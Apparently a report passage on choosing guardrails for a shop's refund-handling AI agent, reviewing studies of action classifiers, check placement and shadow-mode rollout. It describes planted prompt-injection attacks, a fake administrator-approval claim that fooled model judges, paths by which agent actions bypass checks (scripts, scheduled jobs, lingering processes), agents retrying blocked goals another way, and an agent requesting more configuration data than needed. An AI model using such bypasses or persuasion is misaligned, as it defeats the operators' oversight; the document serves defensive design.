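A text classifier can check the agent's proposed action instead of its reply. Ray tried this with Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to detect harmful content. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, it caught 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the permitted calls. On material from AgentDojo, it caught 54% of the planted attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate tasks.

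Both samples are small. The 54% is 19 of 35 attacks, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 70%, and the 9% is probably three calls. The AgentDojo items were also instructions without the task or tool call around them. An instruction to send money to an account is harmless as content but becomes a violation when it comes from a stranger's email instead of the user, and Llama Guard's input didn't include the source.

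In another experiment, Ray built 123 pairs in which the tool call and the instruction were identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A check given only the call must score both versions the same. When a 7-billion-parameter model was also given the source, it rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest. The shop's action check therefore needs information about who requested the refund and a model capable of using it.

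*AgentTrust* compares several checks on 300 actions, such as deleting files or sending data over a network. The comparison favours the paper's own tool, because the author also wrote the scenarios and assigned the correct answers.

| Check | False alarms | Harmful actions missed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 text patterns | 0% | 88.4% | under 1 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 96.2% | 0% | 3.6 s |
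| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.3 s |
| AgentTrust's fixed rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 2 ms |
| The same rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1.5 s |

Lost work alone is a poor basis for choosing a check. The 50 patterns raised no false alarms but missed nearly nine in ten harmful actions. The false-alarm rates are somewhat higher than the rates of wrongful blocks because they include warnings, which let the action run.

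NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, flagged almost every safe action. The paper attributes this to a design meant for chatbots. But DeepSeek-V3, the model NeMo used to make its decisions, had a false-alarm rate of only 7.5% when asked directly, so the prompt or the set-up may be the cause. The author couldn't reach the service that hosts Llama Guard 3, so the comparison includes no dedicated content classifier.

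The fixed rules did about as well on 630 more scenarios, where they had a 2.1% false alarm rate and missed 6.4% of harmful actions. However, the author had added rules after seeing which of those scenarios the tool got wrong, so this isn't a test on unseen cases.

Having DeepSeek-V3 check every action that the rules hadn't blocked cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% but almost quadrupled false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a missed harm would have to be about 1,450 times as bad as a false alarm to justify adding the model. In a pilot, the tool consulted the model only when the rules returned a warning or flagged the action for review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the added false alarms, so a missed harm would have to be about 550 times as bad as a false alarm.

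### The better check can depend on the model

Verma and colleagues report the share of unsafe executions for each model separately, and the averages hide a reversal.

| Model | No guardrail | Text-only check | Pre-action check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% |

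The text-only check did much better than the action check with Claude, and worse with GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The researchers attribute this to Claude's tendency not to make the call when it refuses in words. That can't be the full explanation, because the check has nothing to stop if Claude never makes the call. The text check must also have stopped calls that Claude did propose, probably because the accompanying text revealed the problem.

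If each percentage is based on 250 runs, as the figures suggest, Claude had 6 unsafe runs with the text check and 17 with the action check. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison (p is about 0.02), but this is the most striking of four, which weakens the evidence. The counts would be 18 and 13 for GPT-5.2, and 22 and 14 for Gemini, and chance could explain either difference. I would test both checks on the model the shop uses rather than conclude from the table that Claude needs text checks and Gemini needs action checks.

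In the financial scenarios, which are closest to the shop's work, unsafe executions rose from 4.5% without a guardrail to 6.5% with the text-only check. The difference is probably four runs, so it doesn't show that the text check did harm, but it gives the shop no reason to rely on a text-only check for refunds.

A new model version can also change the risk. GPT-5.3's replies failed the content check less often than GPT-5.2's in all four fields where both had enough replies to compare, but GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls at twice the rate. A company that upgraded because the new model wrote safer text could end up with an agent that does more damage.

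### Actions that never reach the check

Catch rates and false-positive rates cover only the actions that reach a check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) set out to measure how many never reach it. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool server over the web, writing a file directly, or leaving a job for a scheduler to run later. They then compare eight designs for placing a check. An action is "checked" if it passes through the check, "bypassed" if it takes effect without doing so, and "prevented" if something else, such as a network filter, closes the path.

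A basic gateway, which sits between the agent and its tool servers, is guaranteed to check only one of the 15 paths. Permission checks built into the agent's own software cover five. Every design outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, misses another five, even when those designs are combined. The missed paths include direct file operations, scheduled jobs and programs that keep running after the tool call ends.

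A check in the kernel could observe at least 13 paths, but it has access to file names and network addresses rather than refunds and order numbers. Real products may also cover less than their position allows. In a test with 15 actions, the kernel-level product ActPlane missed eight, including all seven tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues ran actions on only four of the paths and derived the results for the others from the designs. They also measured only coverage, so an action counted as checked may still get the wrong verdict.

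A check with poor coverage can seem to interfere little with useful work only because it misses many actions. Suppose the shop's agent can run scripts, and 60% of the actions that change something happen inside scripts that the gateway never sees. If the gateway wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate calls it sees, it blocks only 0.8% of all legitimate changes. If it catches 80% of the harmful calls it sees, and harm is spread evenly, it catches only 32% of all harmful changes. A test of task completion would show how little legitimate work the gateway blocks, but not how much harm it misses. Coverage was also a problem in the stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, where all 51 harmful file edits skipped the classifier.

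### Sorting the support agent's actions

To choose checks for its agent, the shop should start with what the agent can do and which of those actions the shop can undo.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Search the refund policy | Nothing to undo | None |
| Look up an order | No, if it exposes someone else's data | Fixed rule: the customer's own orders only |
| Cancel a replacement | Yes, until it ships | Fixed rule: not yet shipped |
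| Refund the original card | Rarely | Fixed rules, then a model check if unclear |
| Refund a new card | No | Fixed rules, then always a model check |
| Delete order records | No | Remove the tool |
| Send a reply | No | Text check |

A support agent doesn't need to delete order records, so the shop can remove that tool and avoid both the harm and the false alarms. To keep the agent from bypassing the check, the shop should also give it no scripts or shell and have the payment service accept refund calls only from the gateway. If the agent later needs scripts, for example to process returns in bulk, the shop should run them without network access or payment credentials.

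The order in the table depends on how payments work. If the shop held every refund for a day before sending the money, it could reverse a wrong refund during that time. It could then let the agent proceed and review doubtful refunds during the delay, so a false alarm wouldn't make the customer wait any longer than that day.

### Fixed rules first, then a model for the unclear cases

Fixed rules should check anything the shop can look up. The order must exist and belong to the logged-in customer. Total refunds for the order, including the new one, must not exceed the price paid. Checking the total matters because a limit on single refunds would allow two 40-euro refunds for one 40-euro kettle.

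Ray proves that a check can enforce rules of this kind exactly, as long as the records it reads are correct. Persuasive text also has no effect on these rules, since a comparison of two amounts, for example, doesn't use the text. But when he added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, eight of 11 model judges missed clearly more violations, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points.

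A fixed rule can't be used to check whether a kettle arrived cracked, so some refunds need judgment. In a hypothetical example, a shop's agent proposes 1,020 refunds a month, of which the shop owes 1,000. Rules block some, approve routine ones (under 50 euros, to the original card, and the customer's first this year), and send the rest to a model.

| Stage | Refunds owed | Refunds not owed |
|---|---|---|
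| Agent proposes | 1,000 | 20 |
| Rules block | 5 | 12 |
| Rules pass as routine | 895 | 2 |
| Rules send to the model check | 100 | 6 |
| Model check blocks | 5 | 4 |
| Shop pays | 990 | 4 |

The two checks together wrongly block 10 of the 1,000 refunds that the shop owes, or 1%. If the agent completes four of those refunds by asking for a photo, the loss falls to 0.6 points, well within the shop's margin of 2 points. At 5 euros for a wrong block and 40 euros for a wrong payment, the model check prevents 160 euros of wrong payments at a cost of 25 euros.

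Sending the routine refunds to the model as well would catch about one more wrong payment a month and add about 45 wrong blocks. The shop would save 40 euros and spend 225. Fraudsters may learn what counts as routine, though, so staff should inspect a random sample of routine refunds. If staff estimate from the sample that nine or more a month are not owed, checking routine refunds with the model would save at least as much as it costs.

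The shop also needs enough harmful examples to set the model's threshold. Ray tried to calibrate 23 judges so that each would miss at most 5% of violations, but all of them ended up blocking everything because the method needs at least 19 labelled violations for that target and each calibration set had fewer. With six unowed refunds a month reaching the model check, the shop would need more than three months of live cases to collect 19, or records of past fraud.

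A check can be unusable even with enough examples. With a target of 10%, one judge in Ray's test, Gemma-2-9B, wrongly blocked 78% of the legitimate items. Those items were instructions without context. The shop's check would also have the order and the conversation, so it should do better. If it doesn't, the agent should ask for a photo in every unclear case instead of relying on the model's verdict.

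### Text checks for harm done by text

A reply can reveal another customer's address or promise a guarantee that the shop doesn't offer. Refund rules wouldn't catch either problem, so the shop also needs a text check on replies. A fixed pattern can remove card numbers. If a reply makes an unsupported promise, the check should send it back to the model that wrote it, with the reason it failed, since self-repair kept replies useful in Verma and colleagues' test and server-side rewriting didn't. The model should revise the text without access to its tools, because it might otherwise issue the refund again.

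Suppose 30 of 1,000 replies fail the check, self-repair fixes 26, and staff write the other four. If many more replies still failed after repair, the shop could try a separate rewriter that can read the order record, and have people compare its replies with the originals. If attackers often planted instructions in customers' emails, the shop would also want a check on retrieved text, even if the agent completed fewer tasks as a result.

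### From shadow mode to release

The shop should first run the checks on real requests in shadow mode, which records their results without blocking anything. Staff should read every flagged refund and reply, plus a random sample of the others to find what the checks missed. Shadow mode probably doesn't affect the agent, because Cartagena and Teixeira found no significant difference between runs with silent monitoring and runs with none.

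Suppose the checks give the 10 wrong verdicts on 1,000 owed refunds during a month in shadow mode. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the shop can rule out a loss above its margin and start releasing the checks.

Shadow mode can't show what the agent does after a block. Ray proves this with two simple systems that look identical until something is blocked. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. In 389 paired episodes from his AgentDojo reruns, the strict check prevented 34 attacks, but five others succeeded only when the check was on. The shop should therefore review what the agent does after each block in the first weeks, especially when it finds another way to do what was blocked.

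It should also decide in advance when to roll back. One possible limit is 11 wrongly blocked refunds among the first 500 that are owed. If the true rate of wrong blocks is 1%, as in shadow mode, the check would reach that limit by chance in about one in 70 releases. If the true rate is 4%, it would reach the limit about 99% of the time, so the team would catch a fault that serious quickly. At 2% the chance is about 40%, so the limit can't settle borderline cases.

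The shop also needs a separate limit on harm. If it ever refunds more than the price of an order, either a rule is faulty or the agent has found a way around it. One such refund is enough reason to suspend all automatic refunds until someone finds the cause.

If the shop rolls back because of false alarms, it should switch off only the model check, keep the fixed rules on, and send unclear refund requests to staff. Staff would get about 100 of these a month, five times the extra work they can handle, so the shop would have to repair the check within days or ask every customer with an unclear request for a photo.

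A change to the agent calls for another period in shadow mode, even if the checks stay the same. On requests for permitted data, the fixed rules in Cartagena and Teixeira's test flagged 1.8% of runs with the neutral prompt and 7.7% with the prompt that encouraged tool use. They flagged none of Claude's runs and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one flagged run, DeepSeek had to look up a single logging setting, found it, and then requested the whole configuration. The rule correctly flagged that call, although the user's request was harmless. A team that adds a line to its system prompt telling the agent to be more proactive may see its false alarms rise several times over.
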